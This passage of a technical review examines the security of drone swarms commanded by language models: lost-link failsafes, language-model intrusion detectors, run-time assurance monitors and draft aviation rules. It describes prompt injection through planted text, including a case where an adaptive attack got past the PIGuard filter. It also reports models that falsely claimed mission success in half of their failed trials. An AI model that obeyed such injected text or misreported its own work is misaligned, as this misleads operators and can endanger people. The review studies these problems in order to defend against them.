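| Response | Where it works well | What an attacker gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Short interruptions | A stationary drone that is easier to capture or shoot down |
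| Land | Open, empty ground | Control over when, and so roughly where, the drone comes down |
| Return home | A clear route and reliable satellite positioning | An end to the mission, and possibly the location of the launch site |
| Continue the stored mission | A route that someone has checked in advance | A drone that its operator can't redirect or recall |

Long before language models controlled drones, researchers knew that attackers could exploit a drone's response to a lost link. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) pointed out that an attacker can use jamming to pin a drone in place if it hovers when it loses its link. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) added that a thief could wait for the drone to land and take its cargo. Having no failsafe can be worse. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), a small Crazyflie drone without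 a safe mode crashed when its link was jammed during autonomous flight.

An ArduPilot drone stays in its failsafe mode after the link comes back, until someone selects another mode, so just over five seconds of jamming could take it out of the mission. In a swarm controlled by a language model, the tool server should report the change of mode clearly, or the model may keep planning as though the drone were still on the mission.

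A drone may respond differently if satellite navigation is jammed too. If the position is unusable, ArduPilot lands instead of returning. PX4 tries to return, then to land, and descends if it can do neither. When several failsafes start at once, PX4 carries out the most severe one, so an operator needs to check combinations of failsafes as well as each setting.

One jammer may also trigger the same response in every drone. If ten drones fly home at the same altitude, they could collide where their routes cross. The operator can reduce this risk by giving each drone a different return altitude.

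Continuing the mission gives the attacker the least influence over where the drone goes, but it removes human control. If text planted by an attacker has led the model to upload a harmful route inside the geofence, the operator could not stop the drone while the link is jammed. For a routine survey over empty land, a stored route that ends with a return and landing seems a reasonable compromise. Near people, landing or returning early is usually easier to justify.

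### Letting the server hold the mission

A mission depends less on the model link if the model sends the whole plan at the start. DroneServer calls this a managed mission. The model sends the plan in one tool call, and the server then checks the drone about every two seconds until the mission ends.

Ramos Silva and Burke tested the loss of a link in simulation, with a script in place of a language model. The script started a survey and then lost contact with the server for four minutes. The drone still completed all 19 mission items in 37.8 minutes. In another run, they killed the client program halfway through the survey, and the drone reached 27 of 28 items.

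Language models did much worse when they supervised a long mission themselves. Three of nine scored trials passed, and only one had passed before the researchers raised the limits on turns and cost. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the 37.8-minute flight was a different mission and each model had only one scored trial. Still, the result fits the models' poor sense of time elsewhere in the study.

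In both interrupted flights, the client lost its connection to the server, while the server could still reach the aircraft. The tests therefore support using managed missions when the model link fails, but they provide little evidence about a jammed command link. If that link were jammed, the drone would depend on the plan stored in its autopilot and on a failsafe setting that let it continue. On the real ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft, the researchers had set the link-loss failsafe to land.

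The software that holds the mission can also fail. In 13 PX4 trials, DroneServer accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone didn't fly it. A server can't replace the model's judgement if something unexpected happens, such as a survey drone finding a fire.

### Moving the model closer

Running the model on a laptop near the drones removes the need for an internet link, but small models have controlled drones poorly. Ramos Silva and Burke tested four models on a laptop, each on eight simulated missions. Two passed only the basic take-off and landing mission and the geofence mission, in which the server blocked their commands. A third passed one mission, and the fourth produced no reply.

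The long list of tools, which filled 60 to 73% of the text the models could take in at once, was one possible cause. So the researchers tried a fixed set of 25 tools, and a search function that loaded a tool's description only when the model needed it. The table shows how many of 15 trials each model passed.

| Model | All 98 tools | 25 tools | Tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
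| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opening request shrank to about 6,000 tokens with 25 tools and about 1,600 with tool search, but only Gemma with 25 tools clearly improved. No trial failed because a tool was missing, so most failures came from the models' own mistakes. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models of the same size may do better.

A local model isn't always faster than one reached over the internet. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a model on a nearby computer took an average of 8.6 seconds to answer. Over the internet, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds and GPT-5 took 25.8.

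Models on the aircraft face tighter limits. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested small models without having them fly a drone. They gave the models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, each with seven possible actions. On a robotics board of the kind a drone could carry, a model with 2.6 billion parameters answered 68.3% correctly, compared with 25.3% for always choosing the most common answer. It took about 6.3 seconds per question.

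They also tested four models built to choose among fixed options. The best scored 77.65% on a desktop computer, but three of the four never ran on the board. Moving a model to new hardware can change its decisions. The model that scored 68.3% answered one question in nine differently on the board than on the desktop, although both used the same model file. An operator therefore has to test a model on the computer the drone will carry.

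Larger models answer much more slowly on limited hardware. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports that a model with 1.8 billion parameters took 2.3 seconds to answer on a system similar to a drone's computer, while one with 11 billion took 31 seconds.

One solution is to ask the model before the answer is urgent. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a computer that weighs about 180 grams. When the drone encounters a new kind of object, the model decides whether it is likely to move and how much room to leave around it. This takes about 0.8 seconds, and the drone reuses the answer whenever it sees that kind of object again. A conventional planner steers the drone.

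In simulated landings near moving people, this system succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 34% for the same planner without it. When the model lacked reference notes and a fixed output format, only 6% of landings succeeded. In a separate simulated flight through a town, the drone had all the answers stored from the start and never queried the model. In *AERIS* (2026), small language models similarly give occasional directions, while a faster control layer keeps the drone flying between them.

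Training on drone flights can also make a small model more useful. Park and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on examples of drone flight, which raised its success rate in simulation from 0% to 31%. It took only 0.6 seconds per step and outperformed the frontier models in real flights. However, it ran on a data-centre graphics card on the ground, so jamming could still have cut its link to the drone.

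Few projects let an onboard language model control a drone directly. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) puts the share at 5.4% among researchers and 10.7% among developers. The test results support this caution. Small onboard models can choose among a few prepared options within seconds, but none of these studies showed one managing a long mission alone. For now, it makes more sense to use a larger model on the ground while the link works and give the drone a stored plan and simple onboard rules for when it doesn't.

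### Jamming in the field

Barajas and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10,000 drones are lost per month in the war in Ukraine, mostly to jamming and false satellite signals. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes, which matters because a drone that flies without a radio link can still follow a false satellite position.

According to a 2026 Hoover Institution note, much of the war has taken place without usable GPS, and many drones operate largely on their own. The note also mentions sensors, still under development, that could let a drone find its position from small variations in the Earth's magnetic field.

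Not every military has responded to jamming by having its drones operate without a link. According to the same note, high-altitude U.S. drones stayed in constant contact with other aircraft in recent operations against Iran. An operator with expensive aircraft and several kinds of link can keep them connected, while small, cheap drones near the front have fewer alternatives when someone jams their radio.

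Jamming is also a problem in the Pentagon's swarm contest. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* says that drones in a jammed area need enough onboard computing power to operate semi-independently and adapt when others are lost. People familiar with the contest recommend using the language model only to translate orders. If it does only that and finishes before take-off, the drones don't need it to carry out the orders they already have, though later jamming can still block new ones.

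## Can language models help to defend the links?

Language models can help to defend a swarm's links, but the case for using them is strongest for tasks that don't need an instant response, such as looking for weaknesses before a flight or interpreting an alarm from other software. Several research groups report high accuracy for attack detectors that include a language model, but how much the model contributes is much less clear. The groups tested their detectors with simulations, recorded network traffic or false data injected in software instead of radio attacks.

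### Jobs for a language model

An intrusion detector, a program that watches traffic or telemetry for signs of an attack, does not need a language model. *Multi-Layer AI Sensor System for Real-Time GPS Spoofing Detection* describes one that uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate the probability of an attack. It detected 96.67% of false satellite signals and took 0.024 microseconds per decision.

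Such a detector returns only a label or a score. A language model could add that drone 4's reported position jumped by 30 metres while its motion sensors registered no acceleration, so the operator would know where to look. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adaptive and Secure UAV Control* (Dharmalingam, 2026) treats such explanations as a main advantage of Aero-LLM, which runs specialised models on the drone, nearby computers and the cloud. Its detector was 92.6% accurate but took about 850 milliseconds longer than lightweight neural networks. The accuracy figure covers only the alarms, and a convincing but wrong explanation could send the operator to the wrong drone.

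A language model can also help to test a swarm before anyone flies it. Wang and colleagues propose a team of agents that work out how an intruder might move from one drone to the next. They see two obstacles to this. A swarm's configuration and vulnerability data can run to gigabytes, more than a model can process at once, and a model may invent a step in the attack. Their system first converts the data into statements in formal logic, which should help with both problems because the statements are shorter and ordinary software can check whether one follows from another.

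Testing is probably the safest job to give a language model, because the model can take hours to do it, and a false finding wastes an engineer's time but doesn't interrupt a flight. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intrusion Detection for Low-Altitude Economy IoT*, cite a system that drafts a list of threats in about 30 seconds, compared with more than 40 hours by hand, but this comparison doesn't show which threats the list leaves out.

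### A model that tunes the detector

In the detector that Li and colleagues built themselves, the language model does most of its work before take-off:

1. Software turns each recorded traffic session into a greyscale image.
2. A diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, learns what normal traffic looks like.
3. A search program on a ground server looks for a small set of features that separates normal traffic from attacks. The language model watches the search and adjusts its settings.
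4. In flight, a light classifier uses those features to label the traffic. If an unfamiliar device joins, the language model picks the most suitable feature set from those already stored.

The search in step 3 keeps many trial solutions, each of which moves a little in every round:

next move = w × last move + c₁ × pull towards its own best result + c₂ × pull towards the group's best result

If the solutions bunch together too early, the language model can change w, c₁ and c₂ to spread them out again. Simple formulas can also adjust these numbers, but Li and colleagues did not test one in place of the model.

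The system was more than 90% accurate on three public datasets and beat four other detectors. It also needed fewer labelled examples than a standard neural network to reach the same accuracy. Li and colleagues describe this as lower "detection latency", by which they mean the time experts need to label examples of a new attack and retrain the detector, not the time it takes to raise an alarm.

None of the three datasets comes from a drone swarm. The most relevant one contains attacks by compromised devices on the ground, such as flooding a network with traffic. Another, ISCX-VPN, contains ordinary internet use with and without a VPN, so a high score on it shows that a model can classify traffic, not that it can detect attacks. Li and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from aerial networks as an open problem.

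### LLM-LCSA

*LLM-LCSA* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a larger role. A small model on each drone scores how unusual the drone's sensor data looks. A medium model on a nearby server combines the scores and estimates the probability of a threat. If that exceeds 70%, a large model in the cloud examines the past day's records. Eight specialised programs, called experts, then recommend responses such as changing channel or evacuating the area, and the server weights their recommendations according to the type of threat.

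If the cloud model also classifies the activity as malicious, the software multiplies the threat probability by 1.2, up to a maximum of 100%. The published procedure has no step that lowers the probability if the cloud model classifies the activity as harmless, so the most capable model can strengthen a false alarm but not cancel it.

In simulations of eight kinds of attack, accuracy was on average 7.92% higher than that of the best competing algorithm. The main test used 15 drones, and later ones used up to 60. Song and colleagues also report a 44.52% shorter response time, which matches the total of these four stages:

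| Stage | LLM-LCSA | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the threat | 18 ms | 35 ms |
| Deciding on a response | 52 ms | 85 ms |
| Allocating resources | 68 ms | 120 ms |
| Coordinating the drones | 95 ms | 180 ms |
| Total | 233 ms | 420 ms |

Song and colleagues created the comparison system, which nobody actually flies, by averaging three types of system, weighted 40% for fixed rules, 35% for machine learning and 25% for distributed systems. Different weights would have given a different improvement.

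The absolute times are also hard to believe for real language models. The simulation ran on one computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large cloud model. The 52 milliseconds is also less than a tenth of the fastest median turn in the DroneServer study. In another of the paper's experiments, LLM-LCSA began its response 13 seconds after the threat appeared.

Song and colleagues did not test the same system without its language models. The results do not show whether the gain in accuracy came from combining several drones' data, from the eight experts or from the language models.

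### OrbitGuardNet

OrbitGuardNet, which Tariq and Shaukat presented in 2026, detects false signals that imitate those of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. According to Homaei and colleagues, it combines neural networks with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the drone's next position from its motion. A large gap between the predicted and the reported position suggests a false signal. The language model checks the context, which presumably means judging whether a suspicious movement makes sense for the mission. The system performed well in simulation and in flights with three drones, but Homaei and colleagues give no separate result for the language model.

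In those flights, Tariq and Shaukat inserted the false positions in software rather than transmitting a false signal. This avoids disrupting other people's navigation, but it leaves out the effects on the receiver, which may briefly lose the genuine signal or register a change in signal strength. A real attack could leave clues that were absent from the test, or produce messier data than the detector handled there.

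Tests on altered recordings are even weaker, because the recorded flight cannot change in response to the attack. *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation* points out that in a real attack, the false position changes how the drone flies, which in turn changes what its camera and motion sensors measure.

Better data is starting to appear. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used records of 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing. The researchers ignored all satellite data and looked for inconsistencies in the drone's speed, direction and timing. Some of the best results came from models already trained on large sets of time-series data, which suggests that general training can help even when it involves no language.

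### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a detector checks a drone every five seconds and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of checks on normal traffic. An hour contains 3,600 / 5 = 720 checks, so the operator can expect

720 × 0.01 = 7.2 false alarms an hour

from one drone. Ten drones would produce 72, or one every 50 seconds. The table applies the same calculation to other rates, including those that Song and colleagues report for LLM-LCSA and for traditional methods.

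| False-positive rate | False alarms an hour, one drone | Ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (traditional methods) | 63 | 626 |
| 3.2% (LLM-LCSA) | 23 | 230 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 7.2 |

Most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. If one drone flies for ten hours and is under attack for one minute, only 12 of its 7,200 checks fall within the attack. At LLM-LCSA's reported rates, the detector would catch about 11.7 of those 12 and raise about 230 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be genuine. A program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8% of checks, so a figure like "over 90% accuracy" is little evidence that a detector is useful in flight.

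One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row, which adds a five-second delay. The 1% detector would produce a false pair about once every 14 hours per drone if false alarms were independent, but this is unlikely because a gust of wind or a row of trees can disturb several consecutive checks.

A language model could help by checking each alarm before it reaches the operator. At 7.2 alarms an hour, it would have about eight minutes to compare each one with the weather, the route and the other drones' reports. If it dismissed nine in ten false alarms, fewer than one an hour would reach the operator, but it might also dismiss a genuine alarm. Li and colleagues list this sorting among the tasks for a language model, but they did not test it in their experiment.

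Proving that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough takes many hours of flying. To be 95% confident that it raises at most one false alarm in 7,200 independent checks, a tester would need about 21,600 checks of normal flight with no false alarms. That is 30 hours, or 120 flights of 15 minutes each.

### Too slow to block, and open to manipulation

If a detector like Aero-LLM's had to approve every command before it reached the drone, each command would arrive nearly a second late, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel about 4 metres in that time. If commands were sent without waiting for approval, the drone would begin carrying out each one before the detector had finished checking it.

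The detector also has to read data that an attacker may control, so a prompt injection or false figures could mislead it. If a system learns during operation, an attacker may also be able to target the feedback it learns from. After each response, LLM-LCSA updates its record of which experts to trust for which threat, based on how well the response seemed to work. An attacker who could influence that feedback might gradually train the system to consult the wrong expert.

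An attacker may want to set off a false alarm. In an example by Li and colleagues, the system isolates an unscheduled device that tries to join the swarm. If an attacker could make a genuine drone look like an intruder, the defence would remove it from the swarm. LLM-LCSA hands over to a person when its confidence is low, but the confidence it needs to act alone is lower in an emergency, so an attack that looks urgent is more likely to trigger an automatic response.

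Supporters of language models rightly argue that ordinary detectors perform poorly on attacks they have not seen before, but other methods can also address this weakness. AlphaGalileo's press release *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* describes a detector that builds physical constraints into a small neural network. The detector kept more than 92.7% of its accuracy on ten unfamiliar spoofing scenarios and took 0.353 milliseconds per decision.

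### Leaving the blocking to fixed rules

The sensible answer to these objections is to use the language model to investigate and fixed rules to decide what gets through. Fixed rules stay fast as a swarm grows. Homaei and colleagues' checks took about 3 milliseconds in total with 50 drones and 1,000 sensors.

A language model can still help to write detection rules. Li and colleagues describe a design in which one agent proposes a rule, a second corrects its syntax and a third checks whether it works. The agents run on a ground server, and the drone receives only the finished rule. An engineer can read the rule before installing it and run it on records of normal flights to count its false alarms. A misleading log might lead to a bad rule, but the engineer would have time to notice it.

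During a flight, the model's authority should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Asking neighbouring drones to measure their distance from a suspect drone does little harm, so the model could order it alone. Landing the swarm or expelling a member can achieve the attacker's aim, so it makes more sense to reserve those decisions for a person or a rule tested in advance. The experiments with false sensor reports showed that a poor response can do more damage than the attack itself.

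### Attackers can use language models too

Language models can also automate forgery, and researchers have shown part of this in the laboratory. Net-GPT, the attacking component that Dharmalingam uses to produce training data for Aero-LLM, imitated drone traffic with an average accuracy of 95.3%. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks by language-model agents, reports that Net-GPT maintained a position between two communicating parties for 30 minutes without expert help.

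That accuracy measures how closely the generated traffic matched real traffic, not how often attacks would succeed against a flying drone. An attacker would first have to get between the drone and its ground station. Ordinary software can already forge messages on an unsigned MAVLink connection, so a language model mainly adds the ability to continue a plausible exchange and adapt it, while requiring less skill from the attacker.

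Xu and colleagues argue that agents will make attacks much cheaper and more frequent. Their evidence is stronger for ordinary computer networks, where one system broke into test machines in 200 to 400 seconds for less than a dollar, with a 60% success rate. Their example of a self-directed attacker that adapts to defences is a defensive tool that detects anomalies in satellite telemetry. But the survey dates from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so its figures probably understate what an attacker could do now.

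Imitating real messages more closely does not help an attacker forge a signed one, because a language model without the key can only guess the signature. The model could do more harm by finding a flaw in the ground station's software or tricking an employee into revealing the key.

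## How can a system be shown to be secure, and what do the rules require?

Tests can show that a defence stops particular attacks, but they cannot show that it would stop an attack nobody tried. Engineers therefore rely on checks outside the language model that are small enough to test thoroughly and, in principle, to prove correct. No published aviation standard yet explains how to assure AI. The main US cybersecurity requirements for long-distance drone flights were still a proposal in early December 2026.

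### A model's own report is not evidence

The models in the DroneServer study reported success in 62 of the 124 failed trials, so scoring the trials from the models' closing messages would have missed half of the failures.

Ramos Silva and Burke caught the false reports because they judged every trial from records the model could not write to: a separate telemetry recorder, the server's log and a copy of the MAVLink traffic. They then read all 62 transcripts. In 23, an accurate server message read like confirmation. In 5, the server had wrongly reported completion, and in the other 34 nothing from the server supported the model's claim. One model's declaration that its mission was complete appeared right beside the drone's position, which was 1,209 metres from the launch point.

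Most of the failed trials involved no attack. During an attack, planted text could also tell the model to report success.

Flight records can also mislead when their measurements are wrong. In one test on real quadcopters, the model had to pick a compass direction at random and fly one metre that way. A researcher beside the cage saw each aircraft move in the right direction, but the distance came from the autopilot's position estimate, which can be wrong by about a metre. A test of false satellite signals needs an independent measurement of position, such as one from ground cameras, because the drone's log will contain the false position.

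### What a convincing test needs

A success rate means little unless the tester states what the attacker could do. For example, a check that blocks every forgery by an attacker without the key may block none by an attacker who has it. For each attacker, Homaei and colleagues specify which parts of the system the attacker can read and change, which keys they hold, which defences they know about, and how far they can alter the data.

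Security tests also have to let the attacker adapt. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filter PIGuard stopped every standard injection, but 28% of attacks succeeded when a program could revise the injected text.

Testers need clean runs for comparison, but these are hard to get because a language model can produce different commands from the same request. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, and only 14 passed again. Homaei and colleagues removed this variation by storing the model's answer to each prompt and reusing it whenever that prompt recurred. They also set their detection thresholds on separate missions so that the thresholds could not be fitted to the final test.

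Security tests need to measure the attacker's control and the damage to the mission separately. In the five-layer study, the integrity gate removed nearly all of the attacker's control but raised the cost of the attacked mission by 79%. Measuring only control would have made the gate look successful.

The number of trials matters as well. Suppose a model follows a certain planted instruction with probability *p*. The chance that it resists in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean trials:

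*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean trials in a row | The model might still comply up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% of the time |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Nine of the eleven main DroneServer models never carried out a destructive command, but each was shown the planted text only about ten times. A model that complies one time in four could produce the same result by chance, and an attacker might also find more effective wording.

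Scoring rules can affect a result as much as the system being tested. On simulated ArduPilot, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions. One of those missions included a ten-second hold, which the original scoring did not check. When Ramos Silva and Burke included the hold in the score, only one model reached 90%. They also replaced some failed trials with new flights after fixing faults in the server, but never replaced a pass, so the changes could only raise the pass rates. They disclose this and treat the affected rates as upper estimates.

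An ordinary script that calls the same tools is also a useful baseline. One such script passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot and, once the server faults were fixed, all 40 runs on PX4, and it was faster than the models. The models were more useful when the prompt left out the destination. They found the nearest hospital through a map service, flew there and returned in 37 of 51 trials. If an operator knows the route in advance, a script can fly it without a model that planted text could mislead.

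### Benchmarks, simulators, cages and open air

Three benchmarks exist for drones controlled by language models. They score a model's answers, conversations or plans, but according to Ramos Silva and Burke, none of them involves flying an aircraft. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah built UAVBench, which uses flight scenarios generated by a language model, and α³-Bench, which covers drone agents on 6G networks. The third, MultiUAV-Plat, covers task planning for several drones.

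| Evaluation | Who ran it | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and plans, as in UAVBench and α³-Bench | The benchmark's developers, and anyone who reuses it | How a model responds to a hazard or misleading text in a scenario | Whether a server blocks the command, and what the aircraft does |
| Simulated autopilot, as in 1,010 DroneServer trials | The system's developers | Planted instructions, forbidden commands and lost connections | Real radio interference, real sensors and weather |
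| Caged flights, as in 27 DroneServer trials | The system's developers | The same software on real hardware, and a pilot's override | High speed, long range and other air traffic |
| Open-air radio tests, as by McManus and colleagues | The system's developers | Interference between real radios on moving drones | A language model in command |

Benchmarks that score a model's answers take few resources to run, and other researchers can reuse them, as Michelson and colleagues did with 2,000 UAVBench questions. But these benchmarks can't test the safeguards outside the model. In 62 of the DroneServer geofence trials, the model sent a forbidden command and the server stopped it. A benchmark that scored only the model's answers would have recorded 62 failures, although every aircraft stayed inside the fence.

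In the cages, 25 of the 27 scored trials passed. The aircraft weighed less than 250 grams and flew below 3 metres at no more than 2 metres per second. Ramos Silva and Burke describe these flights as demonstrations that provide no evidence about operation in the open. They also flew one aircraft at a time, so the flights did not test a swarm's coordination link.

Open-air attacks are harder to arrange because jamming and false satellite signals can disrupt other people's equipment and are generally illegal to transmit without permission. Researchers often alter the drone's position data in software instead, as in the OrbitGuardNet flights. Nobody appears to have published a test of a radio attack on a swarm commanded by a language model.

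Independent testing is also scarce. No outside party reviewed or tested DroneServer, although it has 937 automated tests of single functions and 116 that run the server against a simulated autopilot. A separate automated review found further defects, which Ramos Silva and Burke fixed.

### Run-time assurance

Nobody can currently prove that a language model will always give a safe command. The model has billions of parameters, and no formal specification defines the correct answer to a request in ordinary language. Run-time assurance avoids the need for such a proof by placing a simple monitor between the complex component and the aircraft. The standards body ASTM International sets out the practice for aircraft in its standard F3269. With a language model in command, it would work like this:

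1. The model proposes an action.
2. The monitor compares the action, or the aircraft's current state, with fixed limits.
3. If everything is within the limits, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to a simple recovery function, which might hold position or land.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the recovery function, but not the model. A formal safety assessment determines how rigorous the verification has to be.

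The monitor has to act before the drone reaches a limit, because a drone can't stop instantly. For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

A drone flying at 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, travels 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 metres before it stops. The recovery function therefore has to take over at least that far from the fence.

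This margin works only if the drone's measured position is accurate. If an attacker shifts the satellite-derived position by 10 metres, so that the drone seems further inside the fence than it is, the monitor will react 10 metres too late and the drone will stop 10 metres outside the fence. Run-time assurance limits the effects of the model's mistakes, but the monitor's inputs still need protection.

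DroneServer follows the same pattern but does not meet the standard, as Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge. They did not develop its monitor to a formally assessed level, and the monitor mostly refuses commands instead of taking control. A refusal is enough when the harmful command has not yet left the server, but it cannot stop a drone that wind or an earlier command is already carrying towards the fence.

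Monitoring alone would probably not satisfy a regulator. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient for certifying machine learning at every level of risk. Run-time monitoring, formal verification and limits built into the design each met only some of the objectives.

### What Europe proposes for language models

Ramos Silva and Burke found only one regulator's guidance that addresses language models, a draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The agency published the draft, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The guidance is still being developed, and nobody has to comply with it.

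The draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component because the user cannot control how its developer designed it. Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. EASA would allow a language model only up to level D, the lowest level with any objectives, and only where it could not contribute to a hazard worse than a slight degradation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites work that took other machine-learning systems, such as one that classifies runway signs, up to level C.

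To argue that a swarm is safe, an operator would therefore have to rely on a monitor and a means of stopping the aircraft, each of which would need its own assurance. Showing that the language model usually refuses harmful requests would not be enough.

The draft also comes close to covering swarms. EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person, from level 0, for systems that only gather and analyse information, to level 3, for those that can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. One example of level 3A is an operator supervising a fleet of unmanned aircraft, and Ramos Silva and Burke think DroneServer would most likely belong there. For the highest level of automation, EASA proposes an independent system that can constrain or override the AI and alert the operator. DroneServer can constrain the model but does not alert anyone.

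Binding European rules are further away. In November 2025, EASA published a separate proposal for detailed AI specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, according to the agency's paper for a September aviation conference (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported plans for a second proposal, which would add that general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

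The first industry standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still a draft in November 2026. Its developers, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, aimed to publish it on 31 December. The first issue will cover only supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and only systems that do not change in service. A hosted language model fits both conditions poorly, because its training goes well beyond labelled examples and its provider may update it at any time.

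### The proposed US duties

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA, 2025). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July. The legal deadline for the final rule is 7 December.

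The law firm Crowell & Moring has summarised the proposed cybersecurity duties in Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025):

| Who | Protection | Reports to the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | A written policy, reviewed every year, for preventing unauthorised access, limiting staff access and responding to attacks | Incidents that cause loss of control or unauthorised access, within 96 hours |
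| Automated data services, such as drone traffic management | A similar policy, with data on how well it works | Unauthorised access and unscheduled outages |
| Manufacturers | Protection of equipment, systems and networks from unauthorised electronic interference | Any identified hazard, within 10 days |

The proposal sets goals but doesn't specify how to meet them. Crowell & Moring mention no requirement to sign MAVLink messages or encrypt a particular link, and they warn that this flexibility leaves "risky room for interpretation". Even so, a manufacturer that shipped a drone with an open command interface would have trouble showing that it had protected the aircraft.

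The manufacturers' duty excludes jamming and physical attacks, so a manufacturer could meet it with a drone that has no defence against a blocked link. The 96-hour deadline runs from the incident, not from its discovery, so an operator who finds an intrusion a week later has missed it. Discovery may take even longer if the operator's only account of a flight comes from the language model.

Crowell & Moring's summary mentions neither swarms nor language models. The duties would presumably cover an operator's host application and tool server as part of its network. A company that only hosts the language model does not clearly belong to any of the three groups, even though it receives the mission in readable form.

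The TSA may provide more detail, though not all of it in public. *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that industry representatives would help the agency shape model security programmes for these flights.

Until Part 108 takes effect, the Part 107 rules apply to most small commercial drones in the United States. They require a waiver for one pilot to fly more than one drone at a time, which restricts civilian swarms whatever software controls them.

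### Risk assessment in Europe

European authorities normally approve a small drone for a particular operation instead of certifying the aircraft type. For operations above the lowest risk category, EU Regulation 2019/947 requires operators to have measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. The regulation does not prescribe a protocol or cipher.

The accepted way to assess such an operation is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities maintains. SORA is a way to show compliance, not a law. It rates the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines how much evidence the operator must supply about the drone's design and operation. Ramos Silva and Burke say DroneServer would need such an assessment before any flight outside a cage.

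SORA rates the operation, not the kind of software in command, so using a language model does not by itself change a flight's class. The operator still has to account for what the model might do. For a swarm, the assessment should also include failures that affect every drone at once, such as a jammed band or a stolen group key, because assessing each drone separately could miss them.
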